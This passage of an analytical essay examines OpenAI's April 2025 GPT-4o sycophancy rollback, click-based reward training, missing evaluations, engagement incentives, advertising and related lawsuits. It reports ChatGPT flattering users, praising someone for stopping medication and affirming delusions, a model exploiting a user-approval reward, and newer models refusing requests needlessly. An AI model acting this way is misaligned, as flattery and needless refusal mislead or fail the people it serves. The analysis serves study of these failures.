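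Some users reported more serious cases. One Reddit user said that when they told ChatGPT they had decided to stop taking medication, it replied, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey". Gerken reports in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* that OpenAI declined to comment on that case when the BBC asked. Another user wrote that they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT praised them for speaking their truth "so clearly and powerfully". A third said that after an hour of conversation, the model insisted they were a messenger from God.

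Many of these people were joking or testing the model, and people share the most shocking screenshots, so the collection can't show how often ChatGPT behaved this way. OpenAI's own description is better evidence that the problem went beyond a few unusual answers. The company said the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

On Sunday, April 27, Altman wrote that the "last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though he thought some parts were very good. After watching early usage and feedback for two days, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation.

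Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, published a comparison of the old and new prompts after a hacker extracted them. The old prompt included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". The new one included instructions to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee publicly blamed the original instructions and called the change an antidote. OpenAI later confirmed that the phrase about matching the user's vibe had not caused the problem, and other observers said it had been in the prompt for much longer.

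The new instructions were a stopgap, because a system prompt changes a model's input but not the habits stored in its parameters during training. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, made this point at the time. Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, told Reddit users that system prompts were too blunt to teach a model something as delicate as disagreeing gracefully.

OpenAI therefore started replacing the whole model with the earlier version on Monday, April 28, while the teams that work on ChatGPT met in an improvised war room in San Francisco. It spread the change over about 24 hours to keep the service stable, switching free users before paying customers. On Tuesday it published its first statement, four days after it finished rolling out the update.

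### What OpenAI thinks went wrong

In that statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In another statement three days later, it said that the update had combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial in separate tests, but OpenAI said that together they might have tipped the model into sycophancy.

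The new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks was the most important change for the effect premise. OpenAI believed that the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so it had probably amplified the shift. This fits how mixed rewards add up, since a user signal can do damage well before it outweighs the others.

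Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open language models, guessed in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict clicks on single answers. Standard reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same request, so people's preference for one must come from a difference between the answers. A thumbs-up on a single answer may also depend on the user's mood or the point the conversation has reached. Meta's reward for heart reactions had the same weakness, and the model trained on it learned to say goodbye. Lambert also thought the new reward was probably too easy to exploit, because reinforcement learning tends to improve whichever score is easiest to raise.

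Thumbs-up clicks may be riskier to train on than thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI defended using click feedback by saying that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Lambert agreed that people click thumbs-down in frustration, but had long wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up. A company could use thumbs-down clicks to find broken answers without rewarding the model for collecting praise, but OpenAI did not report trying this.

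There is less evidence that memory was a cause. OpenAI had seen cases where it made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. In later experiments by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a short user profile increased inappropriate agreement. This makes it more plausible that memory contributed to the April problem, but doesn't show that it contributed much.

OpenAI called all this an early assessment, and it published no test that isolated each change. Such a test would train the same starting model with every combination of the three changes, including none, and put the same questions to all eight versions. The results would show whether the thumbs reward caused the problem alone or only in combination with other changes. The Times gives a more definite account, in which the teams examining HH concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Their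 finding deserves some credence because they could inspect the training, but nobody outside OpenAI can check how they reached it.

### The version that OpenAI restored

OpenAI replaced HH with a version from late March, known internally as GG. OpenAI said GG's behaviour was more balanced, which was true compared with HH. But Altman had complained about the last couple of updates, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of those he meant. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

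After the rollback, a CNN reporter asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god (CNN, 2025). ChatGPT first offered ways to explore the idea metaphorically, then said that no evidence supported it literally. xAI's chatbot Grok replied, "Nah, you're not a god". One exchange with ChatGPT proves little, but it suggests what a milder form of sycophancy looks like.

OpenAI said that the April update introduced the thumbs reward, so the reward can't explain why the March version was already too flattering. At most, it explains why the flattery became so much worse.

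Users' choices between answers may also have contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. A Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), attributes the sycophancy partly to OpenAI's shift from professional evaluations towards one-click feedback from users. According to a second Journal report, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices.

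Side-by-side choices avoid the difficulty with single clicks because both answers respond to the same request, but the person choosing is still the person who made the request. In a comment that Lambert quotes, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman suggested that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the request and judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues later made the same conjecture.

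The second Journal report may also change how to understand OpenAI's May 2 statement, which could easily be read to mean that the company had just begun to reward its models for pleasing users. If any of the updates trained on side-by-side choices came before April 2025, OpenAI was already training on users' preferences, and the April update took that practice further by adding the thumbs reward. Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used thumbs data in this way before, since it had collected the clicks for years.

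Even without such training, OpenAI's way of choosing versions could have pushed GPT-4o in the same direction. Suppose engineers make several candidates that differ slightly in warmth, release the one users like best, and build the next candidates from it. After a few rounds the model may be much warmer, although nobody asked for that and each step looked small. OpenAI has not published enough about its earlier updates to show whether this happened.

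### Why the checks did not stop it

OpenAI had four main checks that could have caught the problem.

| Check | What it covered | What it found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, on prepared questions | Generally good results |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that blocked the launch |
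| A/B tests | Clicks, side-by-side choices and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some thought that it was slightly off |

The offline tests before launch did not test for sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec said that the assistant should not flatter users or agree with them all the time, and that it should act as a firm sounding board when people asked for criticism. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not part of the release process. The company therefore had the right rule but no routine way to check whether a new model followed it. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and by 2025 more than one was publicly available.

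Such a test might not have stopped the release. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) what it would have shown. Some sycophancy tests check whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees, and a model could pass those while praising every business plan users share. The result would also depend on the baseline. A developer that compares each version only with the last one would have judged HH against GG, which was already too flattering, and might have accepted a modest increase in sycophancy.

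The safety tests were designed mainly to check whether a malicious user could get the model to do harm. In April, the model instead encouraged users who meant no harm to make bad decisions. OpenAI also measured faults such as hallucination and deception, but it used the results mostly to track its overall progress and seldom as grounds for blocking a launch.

The A/B tests probably measured users' reactions accurately. But OpenAI had trained HH partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and then counted the same kind of clicks in the tests. A model that had learned to get thumbs-up clicks through flattery would therefore do well, and more persuasive flattery would improve its results.

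Averages also hide rare harm. Suppose a new version wins 55 percent of side-by-side comparisons but encourages one user in 10,000 to stop taking a medicine they need. In a test on 100,000 people, that would happen to ten. Even if all ten clicked thumbs-down, the average would hardly move, and some would probably click thumbs-up. At the same rate, the harm would affect 50,000 of the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week.

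The expert testers were uneasy about the update but had no measurement to support their concern. OpenAI described its choice as whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". The company released the update because of positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong call. Lambert, who estimates that a company checks hundreds of signals before a release, was sympathetic, since researchers learn to trust what they can measure and new models often seem odd in ways that turn out not to matter.

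Delaying HH was less risky than releasing it, though there was a case for overruling the testers. If a small team in San Francisco could veto whatever felt wrong, its tastes would govern how hundreds of millions of people get answers. But a week's delay would only have made users wait for some improvements in mathematics and memory, while ChatGPT went on working as before. OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples without first proving that they were right.

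### Clicks and complaints

Some people concluded from the episode that user feedback caused the fault, as the sceptics had predicted. Others concluded that user feedback exposed it within days, which is how OpenAI's policy of learning from deployment was supposed to work. The clicks used in training and the complaints that led to the rollback were different kinds of evidence, though both are called feedback.

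Users who click to rate an answer judge only that answer, within moments and usually without giving a reason, and a computer adds their rating to millions of others. The people who complained in April had compared answers from several conversations, often including other people's, and they described a pattern and said what was wrong with it. Somebody at OpenAI then had to read the complaints and decide what to do.

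Some faults are visible only when many responses are compared. Suppose that one idea in five deserves to be called brilliant. A user who hears this once may reasonably believe it. But someone who has seen ChatGPT say it about ten unrelated ideas can calculate that the chance of all ten deserving it is about one in ten million. Each of the ten users might honestly give a thumbs-up, so collecting more of these ratings would not reveal the fault, though the users could notice it by comparing their responses.

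Time can have the same effect on a single person. Sharon Goldman, a journalist at Fortune, noticed that ChatGPT had begun calling her outlines "amazing" and "a game-changer". In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (2025), she admitted the praise felt good until she began to wonder whether the chatbot would ever tell her an idea was second-rate. A click on the first compliment would have recorded her pleasure but not her later doubt. This may partly explain why HH did well in the A/B test and badly in public, although the people who complained may also have been different from those in the test.

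Users who jokingly asked about ideas such as a soggy cereal cafe already knew the right answer, so one reply was enough to expose the model's sycophancy. In effect, they wrote and ran the sycophancy test that OpenAI lacked, without access to the company's systems.

The case against using clicks as feedback is therefore strong. OpenAI thinks the thumbs reward probably contributed, and the A/B results helped persuade it to ignore its testers. But the evidence doesn't show that clicks were enough to cause the flattery on their own. OpenAI was also responsible for the reward weights, the memory feature, the missing test and the decision to launch. Lambert reported that some respected people in AI believed OpenAI had made the model flatter people on purpose and reversed the change only because of the reaction. He thought it was an ordinary mistake in training and evaluation, and the public record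 can be explained without assuming that OpenAI intended it.

Speed is a strong argument for user feedback. OpenAI finished releasing the model on Friday and had decided by Sunday to withdraw it, faster than any outside study could have examined it. The correction premise held for this version because the fault was almost as easy to catch as the one in Russell's story of the robot and the cat.

Less obvious flattery might have remained in GPT-4o. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, commented that people were upset because GPT-4o was so *bad* at being a sycophant. Adler told Goldman that a developer who trains a model not to flatter may instead teach it to avoid flattery only when it would be obvious. GG is a modest example of this difficulty, because OpenAI withdrew the version that had become a public joke and made the milder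 GG its default again.

People who believe the flattery are also unlikely to complain about it. In March, before HH existed, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The emails were a warning sign, but a system that measured only whether users were pleased would have counted them as successes.

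The complaints also did not represent everyone. Jang said that some users had liked the outgoing, emoji-filled personality, especially for brainstorming and design. Lambert wondered whether the new model was a much better assistant for most purposes and unsuitable only for personal reflection and debate. If so, OpenAI disappointed most users by responding to the complaints of a few. Rolling back the update could still have been right, because a more cheerful brainstorming partner is a small benefit compared with the harm of encouraging someone to give up medication. But OpenAI could not have made that judgement by counting clicks or complaints, because it depends on what is in people's interests.

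### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI's most important promise was to block launches over faults of behaviour, including hallucination, deception and personality, based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. If that rule had existed in April, Model Behavior's doubts might have been enough to delay HH. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, to check more thoroughly whether models followed the Model Spec, and to let volunteers try some versions before launch.

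OpenAI also admitted that it had communicated the update badly. It had expected a subtle change, so it had not announced the update prominently, and its release notes contained too little detail. It said it would explain even small updates from then on and list their known limitations. This could make complaints more useful, since people who know that a model has changed can say more precisely what got worse.

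OpenAI also promised to give users more control, with a choice of default personalities and ways to adjust the chatbot during a conversation. These controls would help someone who wants blunt criticism and can't get it, but they would be less help to someone who chooses the friendliest setting and then asks whether to stop taking a medicine.

OpenAI said it would revise how it used feedback in training and give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". Goldman's second thoughts suggest that this would improve on immediate clicks. But Anthropic's study of rated conversations suggests that users can stay satisfied for as long as they hold a false belief. OpenAI did not say how it would measure long-term satisfaction, or how it would distinguish users who came back because the advice had worked from those who came back for more praise.

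According to Georgetown Law, by the end of July 2025 OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes, without technical details, and had not separately arranged for outsiders to verify them. Neither of OpenAI's statements ruled out using thumbs-up clicks as a reward, and in December Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals".

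## Whether makers profit from alignment or from engagement

Altman's call for better use of user signals in December 2025 had a commercial reason. According to Schechner and colleagues, relying on users' clicks had helped make GPT-4o flatter people and had raised the number of daily ChatGPT users. Someone who worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump. If the training that made an assistant flatter people also made it more popular, the incentive premise, that makers profit from aligned products, is doubtful in at least that case.

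A maker can earn money because its assistant does a task correctly, because people like it, or because they use it often. Russell's example of a robot that cooks the family cat fails in all three ways, so it makes the commercial argument for alignment look simpler than it is. If a woman asks an assistant to check her tax return, the correct answer may be short and unwelcome, and she may have no reason to come back until next year. How much the maker gains from that answer depends on which of the three it earns money from.

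| Business model | Pay for correct work | Pay for being liked | Pay for frequent use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales to firms | High where the firm tests the results | Some, when staff choose the tool | High if the firm pays by the amount of text |
| Subscription | High where the user can tell | High, at each renewal | Enough use to justify renewing |
| Advertising | Enough to keep people's trust | High | High, since each answer is another place for an ad |
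| Companion apps | Low, since few users ask for facts | Very high | Very high |

A flat monthly subscription gives makers less incentive to maximize engagement than its reputation suggests. The maker pays for the computing power behind every answer, so a subscriber who talks for five hours a day is less profitable than one who gets what she needs in ten minutes and renews.

### Chai Research and the length of a conversation

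Companion apps come closest to selling engagement. Chai Research runs an app where language models play friends, mentors and fictional characters for millions of daily users. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) openly set out to keep people talking and bring them back.

The researchers labelled the chatbot's messages by whether the user kept talking afterwards and, separately, by whether the user pressed a button to get a different reply. They fitted a small reward model to each label and another to the combination. At each turn the chatbot wrote several replies, normally four, and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest. The researchers gave each version to a separate group of new users and followed them for 30 days. The table compares each version with the same chatbot without a reward model.

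| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a different reply | Users who came back on day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The conversation would continue | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user would not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Using the combined label increased the number of people who came back on day 30 by about 30 percent. In other tests, Chai lengthened conversations by up to 70 percent. Training on approval, or at least on engagement, benefits companies in this market.

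In the first two rows, selecting replies that kept the conversation going lengthened it far more, but oddly, selecting replies that people did not reject brought back about twice as many extra people. The margins of error are about 4.5 points either way, so the size of that difference is uncertain. Less annoyance with the chatbot can't fully explain why more people came back, because all three versions reduced requests for a different reply by about the same amount.

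Chai also tried training on star ratings. About 84 percent of the ratings were four stars out of four, and a reward model that predicted whether a message would get four stars hardly lengthened conversations. Models that predicted whether it would get at least two or at least three stars lengthened them by 9 to 10 percent. Avoiding bad replies worked better than seeking excellent ones, which fits Lambert's suspicion that complaints are more informative than praise.

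Engagement is therefore more than one quantity. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found the same split among users of Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot. People who had the longest conversations started fewer of them, and people who came back most often had shorter ones. A maker that wants return visits may have little reason to prolong conversations.

Chai's users came to be entertained, and many may have got what they wanted. The experiments don't show whether they did, because Irvine and colleagues measured only how people used the app, not how they slept, worked or felt afterwards.

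### Return visits at OpenAI

OpenAI began counting its users more carefully in early 2023, when it hired an audience measurement company to track how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial because researchers were used to judging their work by how impressive it was and asked why it mattered whether people used it. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure.

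OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. It also began showing reminders to take a break during long sessions. OpenAI said it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly as well, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful.

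That inference is reasonable for much of what people do with ChatGPT, since someone who gets a wrong spreadsheet formula will be slower to ask for another. It is less reasonable when the chatbot encourages a false belief. ChatGPT told one Toronto recruiter that he had discovered a formula that would break the internet. A user who believes that also has a strong reason to come back, and a count of daily users doesn't distinguish his return from that of someone who got a correct spreadsheet formula.

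### Heavy use and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 adults were asked to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

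People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end of the month, socialised less, were more emotionally dependent on it and showed more signs of compulsive use. These associations held after the researchers controlled for people's starting scores on the same measures.

The trial does not show that heavy use caused any of this. The researchers randomised the type of chatbot and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more because she was lonelier. Adjusting for her loneliness in the first week would not correct for this. To test whether time itself does harm, researchers would have to randomly assign people to talk for longer or shorter periods.

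The study had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and socialised slightly less, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

Random assignment supports the conclusion that a chatbot's design affects how long people use it. People assigned to text spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the expressive voice. Some of the gap between text and voice may only reflect the slower pace of speech.

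The differences in outcomes are harder to interpret. At equal amounts of use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people with text, and this advantage faded among heavy users. But comparing people at equal amounts of use loses part of the benefit of randomisation. Ten minutes a day was further above the average for text than for the expressive voice, so people who used the chatbot that long may have differed between the two groups from the start.

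In a companion study of ordinary ChatGPT users, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and found that a small group of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. They also surveyed 4,076 users in November 2024. Only a minority thought of ChatGPT as a friend, but heavy users of its voice mode were slightly more likely to see it that way and were slightly more distressed when its voice or personality changed.

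If lonely people talk to a chatbot longest, a company that measures success by time spent will get its best results from users who are doing badly, even if chatting doesn't cause their loneliness. The metric won't show whether the product is helping them or making things worse. A target for daily users has this fault to a lesser degree, because someone who stays five minutes counts as much as someone who stays half an hour.

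### The protests over GPT-5

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated people less and pushed back against delusions. Common Sense Media, a group that advises parents, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two that October. GPT-5 recognised mental health problems better and gave advice suited to each condition, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

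When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users disliked the new model and called it cold, and some said they felt they had lost a friend. After they protested, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to GPT-5, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

If the incentive premise is right, the better-aligned product will earn more. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that OpenAI was under more competitive pressure than ever and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so a rise of that size would mean tens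 of millions of people.

The December "code red" came as competition from Google grew stronger. In a memo, Altman told staff to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks and concentrate on ChatGPT. He also postponed advertising, PPC Land reported, so OpenAI was delaying a source of income to make the product more popular. Investors who value a company by its growth, and a rival that is catching up, are enough to push it towards engagement even if it carries no ads.

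None of this proves that GPT-5 lost users because it was better aligned, since OpenAI has not published figures that separate the effect of the model's manner from that of competition. A cold reply can also be a fault in itself. A grieving person who gets a list of recommendations has a fair complaint, and OpenAI admitted that its newer models could be preachy and refuse requests needlessly.

There was a serious case for giving people GPT-4o back. The users who wanted it had worked with both GPT-4o and its replacement for days or weeks, so their preference rested on much more experience than a thumbs-up does. A novelist who finds that one model gives her better ideas knows more about which model helps her work than OpenAI's staff do. OpenAI calls its policy "treating adults like adults", and most people would resent a shop that refused to sell them something because it flattered them.

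The opposing view also has a history inside OpenAI. In 2020 its staff argued over Replika, a companion app that used the company's language model and whose users often fell in love with their chatbots. Some employees said adults should be free to do what they wanted. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, thought letting Replika use the model was risky. She later said the harm to some users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". On this view, a person whom GPT-4o has convinced of a delusion will sincerely ask to keep GPT-4o, and granting the request respects a choice the product helped produce.

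*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that chatbots should owe users a duty of loyalty, as financial advisers do. A loyal chatbot would sometimes refuse a user's request, and the paper concedes that it is crucial to decide when to refuse without denying people's autonomy. The proposal only partly fits the case of GPT-4o. Loyalty could justify warning subscribers that the older model was worse at recognising distress, but it is much harder to see how it could justify withdrawing the model from everyone, including people who used it for brainstorming.

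OpenAI compromised by separating tone from judgement. It offered personalities such as "friendly" and "candid", made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer, and added controls for enthusiasm. If a model can be warm and still say that a business plan is bad, most of the conflict disappears. The experiments on personal advice described earlier suggest this may be possible, since taking the user's side had the same effect however the advice was delivered. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that training for warmth can make a model less accurate, so this is worth checking.

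On February 13, 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT but left it available for the time being to developers who build on its models. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the model's popularity among users who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers. Out of 800 million users, 0.1 percent would be 800,000 people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported another user revolt, again partly over the newer model's colder personality.

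The retirement slightly supports the premise, because OpenAI was willing to annoy a devoted group of paying customers once it had a replacement that nearly everyone else accepted. However, it had kept the old model for six months after first trying to remove it, and it won people over partly by making the replacement more like the old model.

### A model tuned for votes

Makers can also profit from a well-liked model through publicity. Chatbot Arena publishes a ranking based on visitors' votes between pairs of anonymous models, and a high rank is valuable advertising for a new model.

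When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it publicised the high Arena score of an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had optimised for conversation. The version that people could download ranked far lower when Arena's visitors voted on it.

*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) had warned that models could become fitted to the formats and subjects popular on the site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) also criticised the site's rules, suggesting that some of its problems came from successive concessions to certain large providers. Hiding the models' names prevents voters from favouring a brand, but developers can still learn what voters like, including their taste for agreement on moral questions.

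### Advertising in ChatGPT

On February 9, 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT with adults in the United States on its free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. More expensive plans stayed free of ads. The ads appear below the answers, and OpenAI chooses them based on the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's earlier reactions to ads.

In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that ads would not influence answers, that it would label them clearly and keep conversations private from advertisers, and that it would not show them near subjects such as health or politics. It also promised, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) repeated the promise about answers, but its passage on long-term value left out the sentence about time and described how ads help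 people discover products. The announcement also said the test put the earlier principles into practice, so the omission doesn't show a change of policy.

In August OpenAI said that its ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, which Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue* put at about 2.5 percent of the company's total. The Standard's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reported that by October the ads had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. Advertising can hardly dominate OpenAI's decisions at such a small share of revenue, but few companies ignore a business that reaches a rate of $1 billion a year in its first six months.

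Advertising creates two conflicts, and OpenAI's promises address them unequally. The first is between the advertiser and the user, since an assistant might recommend a sponsor's product over a better one. OpenAI promises independent answers, which would rule this out. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, objects that users cannot check this because they have no access to the training. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but users would also keep trusting biased answers if they could not detect the bias.

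The other conflict is over attention, because even an ad below an unbiased answer earns more if people ask more questions. OpenAI's promise about time spent still allows it to aim for more frequent visits. The company has said it tracks these, and the Code Orange memo made them a target. In *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic gave this conflict as a reason to keep its assistant free of ads. It argued that even ads kept separate from answers would reward longer and more frequent use, though the most useful conversation might be a short one.

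Anthropic has an interest in making OpenAI's business look bad, and it promised only to explain its reasons if it changed its mind about ads. Its argument is valid regardless of its motives, but so is OpenAI's reply that ads let people who can't pay use a better assistant. A student without a subscription is worse off with an ad-free assistant that runs out of messages after ten minutes than with an ad-supported one that lasts longer.

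Advertising can also give a company reason to improve its answers. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a monopoly that chooses the quality, the amount of advertising and the price of each plan. Ads make the service less valuable to consumers, but better service can make the ads more valuable, so the company gains from improving it. The company must also give people a reason to pay for a higher plan. However, the model has a single measure of response quality, so it can't capture the difficult cases, where people enjoy an answer that is worse for them.

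### Lawsuits and laws

Courts and legislatures can change what is profitable. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line to him but also discouraged him from telling his family. After the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. By late November it faced five wrongful-death suits.

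In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies to demand protection against "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14, eight more states sued it: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia.

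The eight suits allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that people would trust it, and that this design led it to reinforce dangerous beliefs. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states want penalties, changes to the product, and the profits they say OpenAI made from young people who were harmed. No court has yet found the allegations to be true.

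OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them. It had introduced a version for teenagers in August, and Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* notes that all the incidents in the complaints may predate that version. The company also said that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to it for learning, information or practical skills. The suits are about the few who use it most, and averages are little guide to their use.

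California's first law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. It exempts tools used only for purposes such as customer service. A similar Washington law, due to take effect in January 2027, also lets users sue.

Two laws from the autumn of 2026 regulate engagement and flattery directly. California's "Adam's Law", as National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains, limits children by default to an hour of continuous use and two hours a day, and turns off notifications meant to bring them back. Only a parent can change these settings. A New York law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 prohibits chatbots from flattering minors or being sycophantic towards them, and from driving engagement in ways that override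 safety measures.

New York's rule is the most direct attempt so far to make sycophancy unprofitable, but the law does not define flattery, a difficulty that researchers also met when they tried to measure sycophancy. If a chatbot tells a child who has solved an equation that this was clever, the reply might be earned praise or an offence. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asked, in Broadband Breakfast's *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026), where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. A cautious company may respond by making its chatbot useless to a discouraged pupil, or by shutting minors out.

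In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over claims that its social media products had harmed teenagers, which showed chatbot makers how much engagement may cost them years later. But lawsuits work best when somebody can document the harm and trace it to the product, which is rarely possible with bad advice like the praise for the friend's restaurant. The new state laws on flattery and time limits protect children, so they would not help an adult who followed such advice.

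### Work that customers can check

The premise that makers profit from alignment holds best in sales to firms. A company that buys an assistant to write software runs that software, so it loses money when the software fails, and it can try another supplier the same day. The person who pays is often not the person who uses the assistant, so flattering the user does little to keep the contract. Cursor's training on code that programmers kept, rather than on praise, fits this pattern.

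Anthropic, which says it earns its revenue from enterprise contracts and paid subscriptions, took in $11.6 billion in the June quarter of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $6.7 billion. A company can therefore fund an advanced assistant without relying on advertising or mass popularity. The figures do not show that customers paid Anthropic for better alignment, since a more capable model would also sell better.

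Firms can also buy the wrong assistant. Developers usually charge them by the amount of text a model reads and writes, so developers earn more from long answers than from short ones until a customer objects to the bill. A manager may choose the assistant with the most impressive demonstration. A security hole that no test detects costs the supplier nothing until an attacker finds it, possibly long after the firm has renewed its contract.

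Whether a maker profits from alignment or from engagement depends less on the type of customer than on whether the person paying learns that an answer was bad soon enough to switch to another product. In much ordinary consumer use, they do. A subscriber who gets a wrong train time or a recipe that doesn't work will find out the same day, so the maker profits from getting those right, as Russell expected. Subscribers usually don't learn in time that advice about a marriage, a delusion or a novel was bad, and the evidence from Chai, GPT-4o's daily users and the protests over GPT-5 suggests that makers profit there from pleasing people.

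The same company may serve both paying businesses and free users, often with closely related models. A lonely person who pays nothing can then benefit from the accuracy that a law firm demands, as long as the developer doesn't retrain the consumer version to get visitors to return.

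## What developers learned by watching assistants in use

Developers have little financial reason to fix a fault that customers enjoy or never discover, so such faults tend to last until somebody looks for them. The correction premise is that faults show up in use and developers fix them. For flattery and false beliefs, whether this happens depends on who looks for the faults and what they do about them.

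Developers can learn from a deployed assistant in two ways. They can turn users' reactions into a reward, so that training makes well-received answers more likely without anyone deciding whether the reactions were right. Their staff can also study conversations for evidence of a fault, agree on what counts as one, write a test for it and change the training until the model does better. Studying conversations is slower and costs more, but it lets people conclude that a popular answer was bad.

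OpenAI's GPT-5 has a router that decides whether a fast model or a slower, more careful one should answer a request. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI keeps training the router on signals that include which answers users prefer and when they switch models themselves. Users who switch to the slower model have probably noticed that the quick answer wasn't good enough, so their switching reflects something users can judge.

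To reduce sycophancy, OpenAI stopped relying on users to judge which answers were too agreeable. It scored the model's answers itself, using conversations that resembled those in ChatGPT, and made the score a reward in training. Users supplied the situations, much as InstructGPT's customers had.

### From a complaint to a test

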